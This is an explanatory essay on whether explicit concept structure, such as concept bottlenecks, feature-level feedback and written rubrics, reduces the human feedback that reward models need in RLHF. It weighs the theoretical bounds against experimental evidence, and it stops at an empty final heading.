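# Can explicit concept structure reduce how much human feedback alignment needs?

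## Human feedback, concept structure and how a saving is counted

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training an AI system on people's judgments of its behavior. Developers use it when they cannot write the goal as a formula. For example, nobody has a formula for tact, but most people can tell which of two answers is more tactful. RLHF became widely known with ChatGPT and remains a standard stage in training language models. It is one of the main tools of alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people want.

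Human judgments are expensive. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) puts the price of a single preference at about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and counts a $500,000 contract with a data vendor among the smaller ones. Researchers therefore want to get the same behavior from fewer judgments. One proposal is to make the system work through concepts, meaning named properties such as truthfulness or safety, so that people can teach and adjust it one property at a time.

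### Demonstrations, preferences and corrections

A demonstration is an example of the desired behavior that a person writes or performs for the model to imitate. Demonstrations usually come first. In the sequence that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes for statisticians, the developer takes a model that has learned to predict text and trains it further on prompts paired with good human answers. Such answers are slow to write, and for a quality like tone there is no single right one, so in the next stage an annotator instead reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. This pick is a preference label. Lambert explains that preference data works so well because it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one.

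People give corrections after the model has acted. They say what was wrong with an output or change it themselves, for example by rewriting a paragraph or pushing a robot's arm into the right position.

Comparisons, corrections and demonstrations can all feed the same training procedure. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, did this with simulated feedback on control tasks such as walking and driving. They turned each correction into a pair with the improved version ranked above the original, and each demonstration into a pair with the expert's behavior ranked above random behavior. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) provides the theory by treating each kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options, which is evidence about what the person values. The set has two options for a comparison, while for a demonstration it contains every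 course of action the person could have shown. One demonstration and one preference label therefore provide very different amounts of evidence and take very different amounts of work, which a count of "labels" hides.

### From preferences to a score

People cannot judge every output a model produces in training. Developers instead fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number r, the answer's score. The usual link between scores and human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

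p(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that 73 of 100 annotators would pick A. A gap of 3 would raise this to 95, and equal scores would give an even split. The prediction depends only on the gap, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same prediction as 2 and 1, and a single score has no meaning on its own.

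Fitting the model means adjusting r to make the labels people gave as probable as possible. The penalty for each label is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the annotator's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 for a label favoring A and 1.31 for a label favoring B, and repeated labels for B would narrow the gap between the two scores and then reverse it. Once the reward model is fitted, further training pushes the language model toward answers that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

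In the simplest version of r that Liu and colleagues describe, the language model turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. The list has 4,096 entries for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. If the list is held fixed, fitting the weights is an ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' lists. The arithmetic is easy to follow, but the reward model is opaque because the entries have no names. A reader who learns that entry 2,107 raised the score still doesn't know what that entry represents.

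### A score built from concepts

Concept structure replaces the anonymous entries with quantities that people can name. In its plainest form the reward is

r = w·c = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ,

where each c is an answer's score on one concept and each w is the weight of that concept. The design comes from Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, who trained networks to grade arthritis in knee x-rays by first predicting ten clinical findings, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint, and then computing the grade from those ten numbers alone. Everything the network knows about the x-ray has to pass through the ten findings, hence "bottleneck".

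In this example, which uses invented weights and scores, a medical question has two answers. Answer A is accurate and terse. Answer B is long and friendly but contains an error.

| Concept | Weight | Score of A | Score of B | Contribution to A | Contribution to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.80 | 0.80 |
| Helpfulness | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 1.20 |
| Length | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
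| Reward | | | | 2.75 | 2.90 |

B wins by 0.15, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to a 54 percent chance that an annotator prefers it. The table also shows why: B loses a full point on truthfulness, regains 0.45 on helpfulness, and takes the lead only because of its length. A developer who thinks length should not count can set that weight to zero. The rewards then become 2.55 for A and 2.00 for B, and the chance that an annotator prefers A rises to 63 percent. A doctor may instead notice that B's error is serious and lower its truthfulness score from 0.4 to 0.1. With the original weights, B's reward then falls to 2.30, and A has a 61 percent chance of being preferred. The doctor's edit corrects a single score, while the developer's changes the reward of every answer the model scores, for better or worse.

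Both edits work only because the reward depends on nothing but the concepts. Koh and colleagues contrast this with networks that predict concepts as an extra training task. Such a network can predict a bone spur from an x-ray, but changing that prediction doesn't change the grade. From here on, concept structure means named quantities on which the final decision depends.

*Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) applies the design to reward models for language. The model uses ten concepts, including helpfulness, truthfulness, safety and readability. Their weights vary with the prompt, so truthfulness can count for more in a medical answer than in a poem. Ten weights are far fewer than 4,096, which is the simplest reason to expect that fewer preference labels would be enough. But the model has to learn the concept scores from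 concept labels, each of which records which of two answers is better on one property. A fully labeled pair has ten concept labels in addition to the preference label.

### Where the concepts come from

The bottleneck is one way to build concepts into a model during training. Companies have begun to try this on whole language models as well as reward models. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announces a model trained on 1.35 trillion tokens (fragments of text) in which a user can suppress or amplify a concept while the model runs, without retraining.

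Another way to use concepts is to ask annotators about them. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024), people compare mushrooms and say which they prefer overall. They also give feature-level feedback by saying which they prefer on features such as size and color, and training uses both kinds of answer. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) had earlier added feature questions to comparisons between two paths for a car, and it states that the approach requires features people can understand. If the aim is to teach a reward function, the model must also represent the features separately, because an answer about color is of little use to a model with no separate term for color.

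A third form is the rubric, which states the concepts as a list of criteria in ordinary language. A model judge, meaning a language model that grades outputs, can apply it. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a request that a museum curator suggest five obscure artifacts. Its ten items range from the hard rule that there be exactly five artifacts to the looser principle that the writing be engaging. Developers can write such criteria themselves or extract them from existing judgments. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), for example, derives written principles from preference data. Whether a rubric counts as concept structure in the strict sense depends on how it is used. If the judge grades each item and a fixed rule adds up the grades, anyone can trace and change the total, but if the judge reads all ten items and returns one verdict, that verdict is not guaranteed to follow from them.

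Finally, researchers can look for concepts in a model that has already been trained. *RewardExplainer* (2026), in its review of work on readable reward models, distinguishes models designed around named dimensions from features found later with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a few active features out of a very large number. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, fitted one to Llama-3 and trained a reward on top of it from ordinary preference labels. The autoencoder for the 8-billion-parameter version works out at 65,536 features, with at most 192 active for any one answer. The reward is again a weighted sum whose weights a person can edit. Last, GPT-4o reads the texts that activate a feature and writes a description of it, such as "ethical considerations". Zhang and colleagues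 chose this approach partly because rating every answer on several dimensions makes annotation much more expensive.

When concepts are found after a network is trained, it is less certain what their names refer to. Koh and colleagues tried to recover bird attributes, such as wing color, from a network that had never been taught them, and got 9 percent wrong, against 3 percent for networks with the attributes built in. A concept that can be recovered may still have little effect on the reward model's score. *reward-lens* (2026) looks for directions in a reward model's internal activity that correspond to properties such as hedging, adds a little more of the property, and measures the change in reward. One unit of hedging moved the reward by 0.71 in the reward model Skywork and by 0.006 in another, ArmoRM. Some of that gap may reflect the models' different scoring scales, but the hedging direction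 was also much less closely aligned with ArmoRM's reward (0.08, against 0.25 for Skywork, where 1 would be a perfect match).

### How to count a saving

Label efficiency is the performance a method reaches with a given number of human labels, or the number of labels it needs to reach a given performance. To measure it, researchers train a system several times on increasing amounts of feedback and plot performance against the number of labels. They then do the same for a rival method. The saving is the difference in the number of labels the two methods need to reach the same target performance.

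*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compares how many preference labels two methods need to reach the same win rate, the share of prompts on which the trained model's answer beats that of a fixed starting model. The standard method needed 200,000 labels to reach a win rate that the paper's own method reached with fewer than 20,000, a saving of more than tenfold. A simulator supplied the labels in place of people. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) starts from the smaller label count instead. It trains a small classifier on 500 labels, uses it to label the remaining data, and finds that between 1,000 and 2,500 original labels would do as well, a saving of between twofold and fivefold.

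Reading the graph vertically, at a fixed number of labels, can make a large saving look small. Asghari and colleagues fit their curves with the formula 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b), where n is the number of labels and a and b are constants. If b were 0.05, ten times as many labels would raise a win rate of 70 percent only to about 73, so a gap of three points would correspond to a tenfold difference in labels. A saving factor measured at one level of performance therefore need not hold at another.

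The harder problem is choosing what to put on the horizontal axis. People use "less human feedback" for four different claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

The most common claim is that a method needs fewer preference labels, or more generally fewer labels of the final decision. On knee x-rays, the bottleneck model of Koh and colleagues matched an ordinary network while training on about a quarter as many images. (On bird photographs, the best bottleneck model and the ordinary network performed similarly.) But each x-ray used to train the bottleneck model was labeled with ten clinical findings as well as a grade, so the model used about 25 × 11 = 275 judgments for every 100 the ordinary network used.

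A method may instead need fewer concept labels than another method that also uses concepts. Laguna and colleagues aimed for this by choosing which concept labels to request, in an experiment where GPT-4o supplied the labels. Such a result reduces the labelling needed to build concept structure, but does not show whether the structure was worth building, since a model without concepts needs no concept labels.

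A saving can also be counted in human hours, which the number of labels tracks only loosely. In the labeling work behind *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a suite of reward models, one comparison took an annotator between ten seconds and five minutes, so a thousand comparisons could mean less than three hours of work or more than eighty. Changing the question can save time even if the number of labels stays the same. In *ARM* (2026), a robotics study with five annotators, people labeled 250 samples in an eight-hour shift when they chose among three simple labels, but only 100 when they had to mark the exact boundaries between subtasks. Extra concept labels might also add little time. As Koh and colleagues point out, a doctor who is already studying an x-ray to grade it may need little more time to note the bone spurs. Human hours fall most when a model does the labeling, at less than a cent per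 judgment by Lambert's estimate, although the number of labels may then go up.

The last claim is that once a model can score truthfulness or safety, a developer with a new purpose may only have to fit new weights. Suppose that teaching the concepts takes 5,000 labels, and that each new task then takes 200 preference labels where an opaque model would take 1,000. The concept model needs fewer labels in total from the seventh task onward, but a developer with only one task needs 5,200 labels instead of 1,000. This kind of saving has some history. According to Koh and colleagues, bottleneck models before 2020 were most popular in settings with very few examples, where concepts learned in one context might carry over to another.

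There are three competing views on what saves the most human feedback. Supporters of concept structure hold that when a system works through named properties, people can teach it more with each judgment and change its behavior with less new data. Supporters of written criteria hold that capable language models can already recognize such properties, so a page of plain instructions can replace most of the labels. Supporters of better-chosen questions hold that ordinary preference labels are enough if the training method requests them for the comparisons the model is likely to learn most from.

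## The view that naming what matters saves feedback

Supporters of concept structure think that ordinary preference training wastes most of what people know about their own preferences. A preference label has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit of information, whether the two answers differ in one respect or in fifty. Suppose the annotator also says which of six properties decided the choice. Six properties have 64 possible subsets, so this answer can carry up to six more bits, and the annotator often knows it already, having just made the choice. Supporters would collect these reasons along with the labels and represent them explicitly in the reward function.

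### Fewer weights to learn

Their statistical argument is about the number of unknown weights. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, studied a reward that is a weighted sum of d known features, with people choosing as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. They proved that fitting the weights to n comparisons in the usual way gives, with probability at least 1 − δ, an error no larger than

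C·√((d + log(1/δ)) / n),

where C is a constant that depends on the range of the rewards. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many labels, and holding it fixed takes a number of labels that grows in step with d. A cleverer fitting procedure would not remove this dependence. Zhu and colleagues also proved that on the hardest problems no method can bring the loss from choosing inferior answers below the order of √(d/n).

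With 4,096 entries for LLaMA 7B and ten concepts, the ratio is 4,096/10, or about 410. At 95 percent confidence, the log term adds 3 to the numerator and denominator, and the ratio falls to 4,099/13, or about 315. If fitting ten weights took 500 labels (an invented figure), fitting 4,096 weights would take roughly 160,000 to 205,000.

An opaque model can narrow this gap if the reward depends on only a few of the 4,096 entries, even if nobody knows which. In *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, Yao, He and Gastpar (2025) proved that when only k of the d weights are nonzero, the best achievable squared error with n labels drops from the order of d/n to the order of k·log(d/k)/n. The number of labels needed for a given error therefore scales with k·log(d/k) instead of d. For k = 10 and d = 4,096, k·log(d/k) is about 60. Ignoring constants, a method that has to find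 the ten relevant entries needs about six times as many labels as one that is given them, but about 68 times fewer than one that estimates all 4,096 weights without assuming sparsity. Most of the theoretical saving therefore comes from the reward depending on few entries, and knowing which ones adds only the final factor of six.

That concession weakens the supporters' case less than it seems to. The method that achieves the best rate must search every possible set of ten entries, which no computer can do at this size. A practical substitute, which penalizes the sum of the absolute weights, comes close (about 83 instead of 60 in this example) if the entries are not too strongly correlated. A preference that depends on few concepts may also still depend on many entries, because a model may spread truthfulness over hundreds of them. Yao and colleagues applied the penalty to human preference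 data with a Llama model whose list has 2,048 entries. The result kept a small fraction of the weights, but still many more than ten. It kept about 4.5 percent (92 entries) when trained on 800 labels from one dataset, and about 7.5 percent (154 entries) when trained on 3,200.

### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The factor of 410 holds only if the developer has the right concepts in advance, can measure them accurately, and needs nothing else to predict the preference. If the list of concepts is incomplete, the last condition fails, and adding more labels can't fix it.

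Koh and colleagues worked out what inaccurate concepts do to the saving in a simplified linear setting. An input of d numbers determines k concepts, up to random noise with variance σ_C², and the concepts determine the final label, up to noise with variance σ_Y². The bottleneck model fits the two steps separately, while the standard model goes straight from input to label. Take the excess error of each model, meaning the part that more data could remove. With many training examples, the bottleneck model's excess error divided by the standard model's is at most

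((k/d)·σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²).

Excess error in this setting is inversely proportional to the number of examples, so a ratio of one half means that the bottleneck model needs half as many. For ten concepts and 4,096 inputs the formula gives these values:

| Concept noise relative to label noise | Ratio of excess errors | Saving in examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002 | 410-fold |
| 1 percent | 0.012 | 81-fold |
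| 10 percent | 0.093 | 11-fold |
| Equal | 0.501 | 2-fold |

Noise does so much damage because the bottleneck model still has to learn to read each concept from all 4,096 inputs, and only clean concept labels make that easy. Every example in the formula also comes with all ten concept labels, so the bottleneck reduces only the number of preference labels needed.

It also matters which comparisons people make, because the error bound of Zhu and colleagues covers only differences that occur in the data. If the accurate answer in every training pair is also the long one, no number of labels will separate the weight of truthfulness from the weight of length. Zhu and colleagues constructed a case with only four possible actions in which picking the action with the highest fitted reward falls short of the best choice by at least 0.1 on average, however many labels one collects. They address this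 by marking down options that the data hardly cover. Names help modestly here, since a developer with ten concepts can look up which of them never varied separately and write comparisons that fill the gap. But Zhu and colleagues point out that a program can also find poorly covered directions without knowing what any of them mean, and those who would rather choose better questions rely on this.

The evidence on concept bottlenecks fits the formula, but it comes from only two datasets. Early versions, built around 2009 to recognize faces and animals, were less accurate than networks trained directly on the final answer. In 2020, a bottleneck model for knee x-rays needed only about a quarter of the images to match an ordinary network. The x-rays were close to an ideal case because radiologists had assessed the concepts, and they use those same findings to decide the grade. The bird photographs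 had 112 attributes and 200 species. Crowdworkers without birding expertise had labeled the attributes, and they disagreed so often (for example, over whether a belly was red or rufous) that Koh and colleagues replaced the individual answers with a majority vote for each species. On the birds, the best bottleneck model had only a slight advantage, and only with small training sets. With all the data, it misidentified the species in 19.9 percent of photographs, compared with 17.5 percent for the ordinary network, and the bottleneck models whose two steps were trained separately were wrong about 24 percent of the time.

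Some later designs, such as the models in *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024), use the concepts but keep a second route from the image to the decision. On artificial images whose concepts didn't help predict the class, these hybrids did no worse than an ordinary network. But because of the second route, editing a concept no longer fully controls the decision.

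### Feedback that points at the relevant feature

Training a bottleneck model requires a value for every concept on every example. Feature-level feedback can require much less labeling, because people may name only the one or two properties that mattered. The idea comes from information retrieval, where researchers in 1990 had users label a document with a topic, such as "sports", and highlight a word that indicated that topic, such as "goalie".

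Poulis and Dasgupta (2017), in *Learning with feature feedback*, worked out how much such highlights can save. In their model every document is a mixture of topics, and only some topics predict the label. The person labels a document and picks out a telling word, and the algorithm adds one to a counter that links the word's topics to that label. Once a topic has collected enough consistent counts, the algorithm treats it as a sign of the label. If the predictive topics are all equally common, the number of documents a person has to label grows as

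(number of predictive topics) × log(number of topics × number of labels).

With two labels, going from 100 topics to 10,000 raises the log term from 5.3 to 9.9, so a hundredfold increase in possible explanations less than doubles the work. Without the highlights, the problem is NP-hard, which means no fast general method is known. Poulis and Dasgupta have to assume that the highlights don't keep pointing to the same wrong topic and that the person doesn't systematically pass over a topic that matters. Both assumptions are milder than requiring perfect answers.

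*Linear Bandits with Feature Feedback* (2019) has a similar result for systems that learn while they act, such as one that recommends articles and lets readers highlight the phrases behind their ratings. The reward lost during learning grows with the number of relevant features, and the system doesn't need a list or count of those features in advance.

People can also limit their reasons to the system's mistakes. *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that labels a new example and shows an earlier example with the same label as its explanation. If it labels a zebra "horse" and shows an earlier horse, the person answers "zebra" and adds "stripes", a feature the zebra has and the horse lacks. The system then adds "no stripes" to its rule for that kind of horse. If the person sorts the world into m groups distinguished by such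 features, there are about m rules, each of which needs at most m − 1 exclusions, so the system makes on the order of m² mistakes in total. For ten groups that is about a hundred mistakes, even if the person could choose from infinitely many features.

Real people are less consistent than this. Dasgupta and Sabato (2020), in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback*, allowed for exceptions such as the platypus, on which the person's answers need not follow the rules. Their algorithm changes a rule only after several examples have called for the same exclusion. With ten groups and five exceptions that all resemble one another, it makes at most 915 mistakes. *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2022) lowers the bound to m(m − 1) + me for m groups and e exceptions, which is 140 in the same case, so a few bad explanations are tolerable.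 Although one quantity determines how many mistakes a system makes with either a perfect or an imperfect teacher in ordinary online learning, where the teacher gives only labels, Bar Oz and Lechner (2025), in *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, proved that the quantity for a perfect teacher is not enough when the teacher also gives explanations and is imperfect. This is a reason for caution about experiments in which a simulated user never errs.

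One reviewer for NeurIPS (2018), which accepted the original paper, worried that the method moves the whole effort of building the model onto the user. The worry has some merit, because the person supplies every distinction in the finished rules and the system only keeps track of them. Supporters can answer that the person was going to draw the distinction anyway to correct the label, and that saying "stripes" takes a second. That answer is convincing for zebras but less so for a legal memo that an expert finds subtly misleading.

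### Reasons for a preference

These theorems are about sorting things into categories. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* brings the same idea to preference labels, and it is the most direct test of the view so far. The reward in this work is a sum of separate terms, one for each feature of a mushroom or a flight, and training minimizes a joint loss:

loss = (1 − β) × (loss on whole examples) + β × (loss on features).

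The first part is the usual Bradley-Terry penalty on the overall choice. The second applies the same penalty feature by feature, so if a user prefers the color of mushroom A, training pushes the reward for A's color above the reward for B's. The researchers tried several values of β and chose 0.5, which weights the two parts equally.

Their second technique uses the features that people leave out of their explanations. Suppose a user prefers mushroom A and cites its color and shape, but not the other four features (texture, height, weight and smell). The method infers that those four did not matter to the choice, so the user would still have preferred A if the two mushrooms had swapped any combination of them. Each of the four can be swapped or left alone, which gives 2⁴ = 16 versions of the pair. One of these is the original, so a single label yields up to 15 additional training pairs (fewer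 if the mushrooms have the same value for some of the four features).

The extra pairs cancel out the effect of unmentioned features. A is the heavier mushroom in half of the 16 versions and B is in the other half, but A always wins, so fitting them all drives the weight on heaviness toward zero. However, the 15 new pairs add no independent evidence, because they all rest on one judgment and on the inference that features the user didn't mention don't matter. If the user did care about smell but forgot to say so, every new pair adds that error to the training data. The researchers limited this risk by assuming only that an unmentioned feature was irrelevant for the values in that pair, not for mushrooms in general.

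In the first experiment, a simulated user answered without error. Each feature had three possible values, and the hidden reward depended on one, three or all six features. The researchers compared plain preference labels, preference labels with feature comparisons, preference labels with swapping, and the full method. They scored each learned reward by the probability it gave to the mushroom that was actually best. The full method reached an accurate reward with the fewest comparisons, plain labels did worst, and the gap was widest when the reward depended on few features. Swapping explains much of this pattern, because a single label can yield 31 extra pairs when one feature is relevant, 7 when three are, and none when all six are.

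These curves measure feedback by the number of mushroom pairs compared. A user who compares a pair overall and on each of six features gives seven answers, while the plain method uses only one. The experiment therefore shows that a pair is more informative when people answer more questions about it, but it does not settle whether seven answers about one pair are more informative than one answer about each of seven pairs.

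The second experiment used flights with eight features, including price, number of stops and airline. It replaced the perfect explanations with real descriptions that people had written in an earlier study. These contained typos and odd requests, such as one for the longest stopover and the fewest stops. GPT-4 turned each description into a list of the features that mattered. Across 20 randomly chosen reward functions, the full method again needed fewer comparisons than learning from plain preference labels.

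The third experiment involved 36 people recruited online, 12 for each of three kinds of question. One group only compared mushrooms, another also compared every feature, and the last also described in words which features were important. Each person answered 30 questions. Rewards trained on the last group's answers were again the most accurate, especially when few features counted. However, the researchers gave participants a reward function, taught them to calculate scores with it, and asked them to answer according to it rather than their own tastes. The study thus shows that people can convey a preference they have been given as a formula. Most people who judge chatbot answers have no such formula, and they may invent some of their reasons afterward.

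People who had to compare every feature took longer than those who gave plain labels (p = 0.03), were more frustrated (p = 0.01) and found their preferences harder to describe (p = 0.02). People who also described the important features showed no significant increase on any of these measures. The researchers conclude that explaining a choice in words is more natural than filling in a form about every feature. That is plausible, but according to the paper, the people who gave descriptions answered the feature questions too, so they should have had at least as much work as those who only compared features. With 12 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference in effort, so it is better evidence that comparing every feature is a burden than that explaining a choice adds no effort.

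### Fewer demonstrations for robots

A robot that learns from demonstrations faces a similar ambiguity. Suppose a person guides its arm along a curve while it carries a mug across a table. The demonstration fits "keep away from the laptop", "stay near me" and "move in curves". More demonstrations would eventually show which one the person meant, but the person might be able to explain it in one sentence.

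In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) built a method around that sentence. IRL stands for inverse reinforcement learning, the standard way of inferring a reward from demonstrations. The robot's situation is described by 19 numbers, which give the position and rotation of its hand and the positions of the table, the laptop and the person. GPT-4o reads the instruction and marks each number as relevant or irrelevant. During training, the method adds random noise to one irrelevant number at a time and penalizes the reward model for any change in its output, so the model learns to ignore those numbers. Setting them to zero would be simpler, but if GPT-4o mistakenly marked a relevant number as irrelevant, the robot would lose information it needs.

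Instructions can be ambiguous too. If the person says only "stay away", a language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and proposes what the detour was meant to avoid. If several answers fit, it returns all of them, and each becomes another training example.

Hwang and colleagues tested the method on handing over a coffee mug, in simulation and with a real robot arm. Simulated users could want the mug close to or far from things like the laptop or a person's face. Each of five features could be wanted, unwanted or irrelevant, giving 3⁵ − 1 = 242 possible preferences, excluding the case where nothing matters. The new method performed up to 15 percent better than earlier methods that also learned from demonstrations and instructions, and it needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations. Since all the methods received instructions, the reduction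 comes from how the new one uses them, which is to mark what matters.

The factor of 4.7 is the best case, and the simulated users' preferences were built from the same features that the instructions described. The finished reward is a four-layer network that turns the 19 numbers and the instruction into a single score, with no term for "distance from the laptop" that anyone could inspect or edit. The result strongly supports feature-level feedback, but it suggests that a learner can benefit from being told what matters without having concept structure in the strict sense.

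### Where the gains shrink

Critics of this view can object that its best results come from small worlds whose builders already knew the features. In the mushroom experiments, the true reward was a weighted sum of six features, and the model being trained was a weighted sum of the same six. Developers are not given the features of a good essay in advance. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* acknowledges that some preferences do not break down into features at all: someone may prefer a football to a basketball without any separate opinion on bounciness or color. It also notes that swapping features is hard with text. Exchanging the weights of two mushrooms is easy, but there is no obvious way to exchange the toxicity of two paragraphs without changing anything else.

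The factor of 410 is also questionable, because it assumes that an opaque model has to learn 4,096 unrelated things. Zhu and colleagues note that meaningful prompts and answers usually occupy only a small part of the space the entries could describe. The lower bound that Yao and colleagues proved for the sparse case also depends on the number of directions in which the compared answers actually differ, which may be far below d. If the answers differed in only 200 directions, ten concepts would give a 20-fold advantage even with perfect measurement. Results on real data are much more modest than the theory. When Yao and colleagues trained whole reward models on human preferences, penalizing the use of many entries raised accuracy by 0.9 percent, and when they trained only the final weights, it raised accuracy by at least 3 percent. Gains of that size can still replace many labels, since accuracy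 rises slowly with data, but they do not look like a 68-fold saving.

The evidence that fits this view least well comes from text classification, where annotators have for years highlighted the passages that support a label. In *Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift*, Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues (2021) observe that highlights clearly helped the simple classifiers of 2007 but had hardly improved accuracy since pretrained language models arrived. They fine-tuned two such models, BERT and ELECTRA, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, with and without highlights. On further film reviews from the same source, ELECTRA scored 93.2 percent without highlights and 91.8 or 93.1 percent with them, depending on the training method, while BERT improved from 85.9 to about 90 percent. On Yelp restaurant reviews, which neither model had trained on, ELECTRA improved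 from 79.0 percent to 84.6 with one method and 94.7 with the other.

The highlights helped ELECTRA little on familiar material but a great deal on unfamiliar material. Koh and colleagues had seen something similar when they pasted birds onto new backgrounds, so that each species appeared in one kind of place during training and another during testing. Bottleneck models got the species wrong about 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the ordinary network. In both cases the named features seem to have kept the model from relying on coincidences in the training data, which hurt accuracy only when they no longer hold. Supporters can fairly say that this is the case that matters for alignment, because people give AI systems requests that no annotator foresaw. But a gain on unfamiliar material is different from reaching the usual accuracy with fewer labels, and a developer who wants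 the second has less reason to pay for highlights.

Katakkar and colleagues also repeated the experiment on natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Highlights brought no clear benefit there, on familiar or unfamiliar data, and ELECTRA often did worse with them. This may be because more words matter in this task and their significance varies more. Annotators marked about 80 percent of all distinct words at least once, compared with about 21 percent in the film reviews. "Horrible" counts against a film almost anywhere, whereas a word that signals a contradiction in one pair of sentences may signal agreement in the next, so highlighting it narrows down very little. By the same reasoning, named concepts should save the most feedback for properties that keep their meaning from one case to the next.

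Where highlights did help, people did not have to supply many. With the first training method, ELECTRA reached 84.5 percent on the Yelp reviews when a quarter of the film reviews had highlights, and 84.6 percent when all of them did.

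## The view that written criteria can stand in for most labels

Highlighted words helped text classifiers much less once the classifiers were built from pretrained language models. Supporters of written criteria expect this pattern to hold generally. They argue that a large language model has been trained on so much text about truthful, tactful and dangerous writing that people only need to say which of these properties count, which takes one sentence. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), a paper on image generation, argues that models have already learned enough about human preferences and lack only "a stable, factorized interface" for applying that knowledge. It proposes a written rubric as the interface.

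Counting bits shows how much this could save. Suppose a model can recognize 1,000 properties and five of them decide what people prefer. There are about 8 × 10¹² ways to choose five properties from 1,000, so identifying the right five takes about 43 bits. If each preference label provided a full bit, 43 labels would in principle be enough, and a person who already knew the five properties could list them on one line. A reward model that starts from anonymous entries also has to learn how to measure each property, which takes far more data.

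### From constitutions to rubrics

Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced constitutional AI in 2022. People write a list of principles, and a language model applies them to produce feedback for training. In 2024, Tong Mu and colleagues at OpenAI published rule-based rewards, which use rules that people write to reward safe answers.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* works backward from labels to criteria. A language model reads one preference pair at a time and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The program groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. For each labeled pair, the model then uses each remaining principle to pick the first answer, the second or neither. The program discards principles that rarely apply or that fail to recover the labels, and ranks the rest by correct picks minus incorrect ones. The top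 few form a constitution, which a model judge reads before it compares new answers.

The researchers tested this on AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons, each labeled by four people. They used 65 pairs to write the constitution and 65 others to check it. GPT-4o did about as well with the constitution as when it was simply asked for the better answer. In the researchers' view, their models had probably been fine-tuned on very similar preferences, so the labels had little to add. They then flipped every label, so that the worse answer counted as the better one. GPT-4o on its own now agreed with 27 percent of the labels, and the constitution raised this to 66 percent. A few dozen labels were enough to convey that the preferences were roughly the opposite of the model's own. Still, reversing all of GPT-4o's own verdicts would have scored 73 percent, so the constitution missed part of a very simple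 rule. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, given the same constitutions, did no better than chance.

### Seventy pairs and five headings

*From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) develops this approach into a method that competes with trained reward models. Later papers call the method Auto-Rubric.

The method starts with a single preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two answers and a label showing which answer a person preferred. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model from Alibaba, reads the pair and writes a rubric that explains the choice. A judge then compares the two answers using that rubric. If the judge picks the answer the person rejected, Qwen3-32B revises the rubric and the judge tries again, for up to ten rounds. On pairs from HelpSteer3, a human-labeled dataset, the judge matched 86 percent of the human choices using early drafts of the rubrics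 and 96 percent using the final versions.

This produces many rubrics that overlap, so the next step selects a small and varied set. The program converts each criterion into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It scores a set of m criteria by its coding rate,

C = ½ log det(I + EᵀE / (ε²m)),

where the columns of E are the embeddings, I is the identity matrix and ε is a tolerance, here 0.5. The determinant grows as the embeddings point in more different directions. If every embedding has length 1, a single criterion scores 0.80. Adding an exact copy leaves the score at 0.80, while adding a criterion with nothing in common with the first raises it to 1.10. A third criterion that repeats one of these two lowers the score to 1.07, because the formula divides by the number of criteria. The program keeps adding whichever candidate raises the score most,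 until the gain is negligible.

The program works through the data ten pairs at a time. The gain in the variety of its criteria turned negative in the sixth batch, and the program stopped after a seventh without improvement. It had used 70 pairs and kept about 60 criteria. Xie and colleagues take the early stop as evidence that a small set of principles governs human preferences. But the stopping rule measures only how varied the criteria are, not whether more pairs would make the judge more accurate. The early stop could also mean that Qwen3-32B explains most preferences with the same few ideas.

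Finally, a language model arranges the criteria under five headings:

- factual accuracy and consistency with the context
- strict compliance with requirements
- clarity and structured presentation
- comprehensive and coherent coverage
- fidelity to narrative and context

Each heading has concrete checks below it. For example, one check under the first heading is that an answer should admit uncertainty instead of guessing. The judge reads the whole rubric before each comparison and returns one verdict. The method never changes any model's weights.

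### The scores and what they compare

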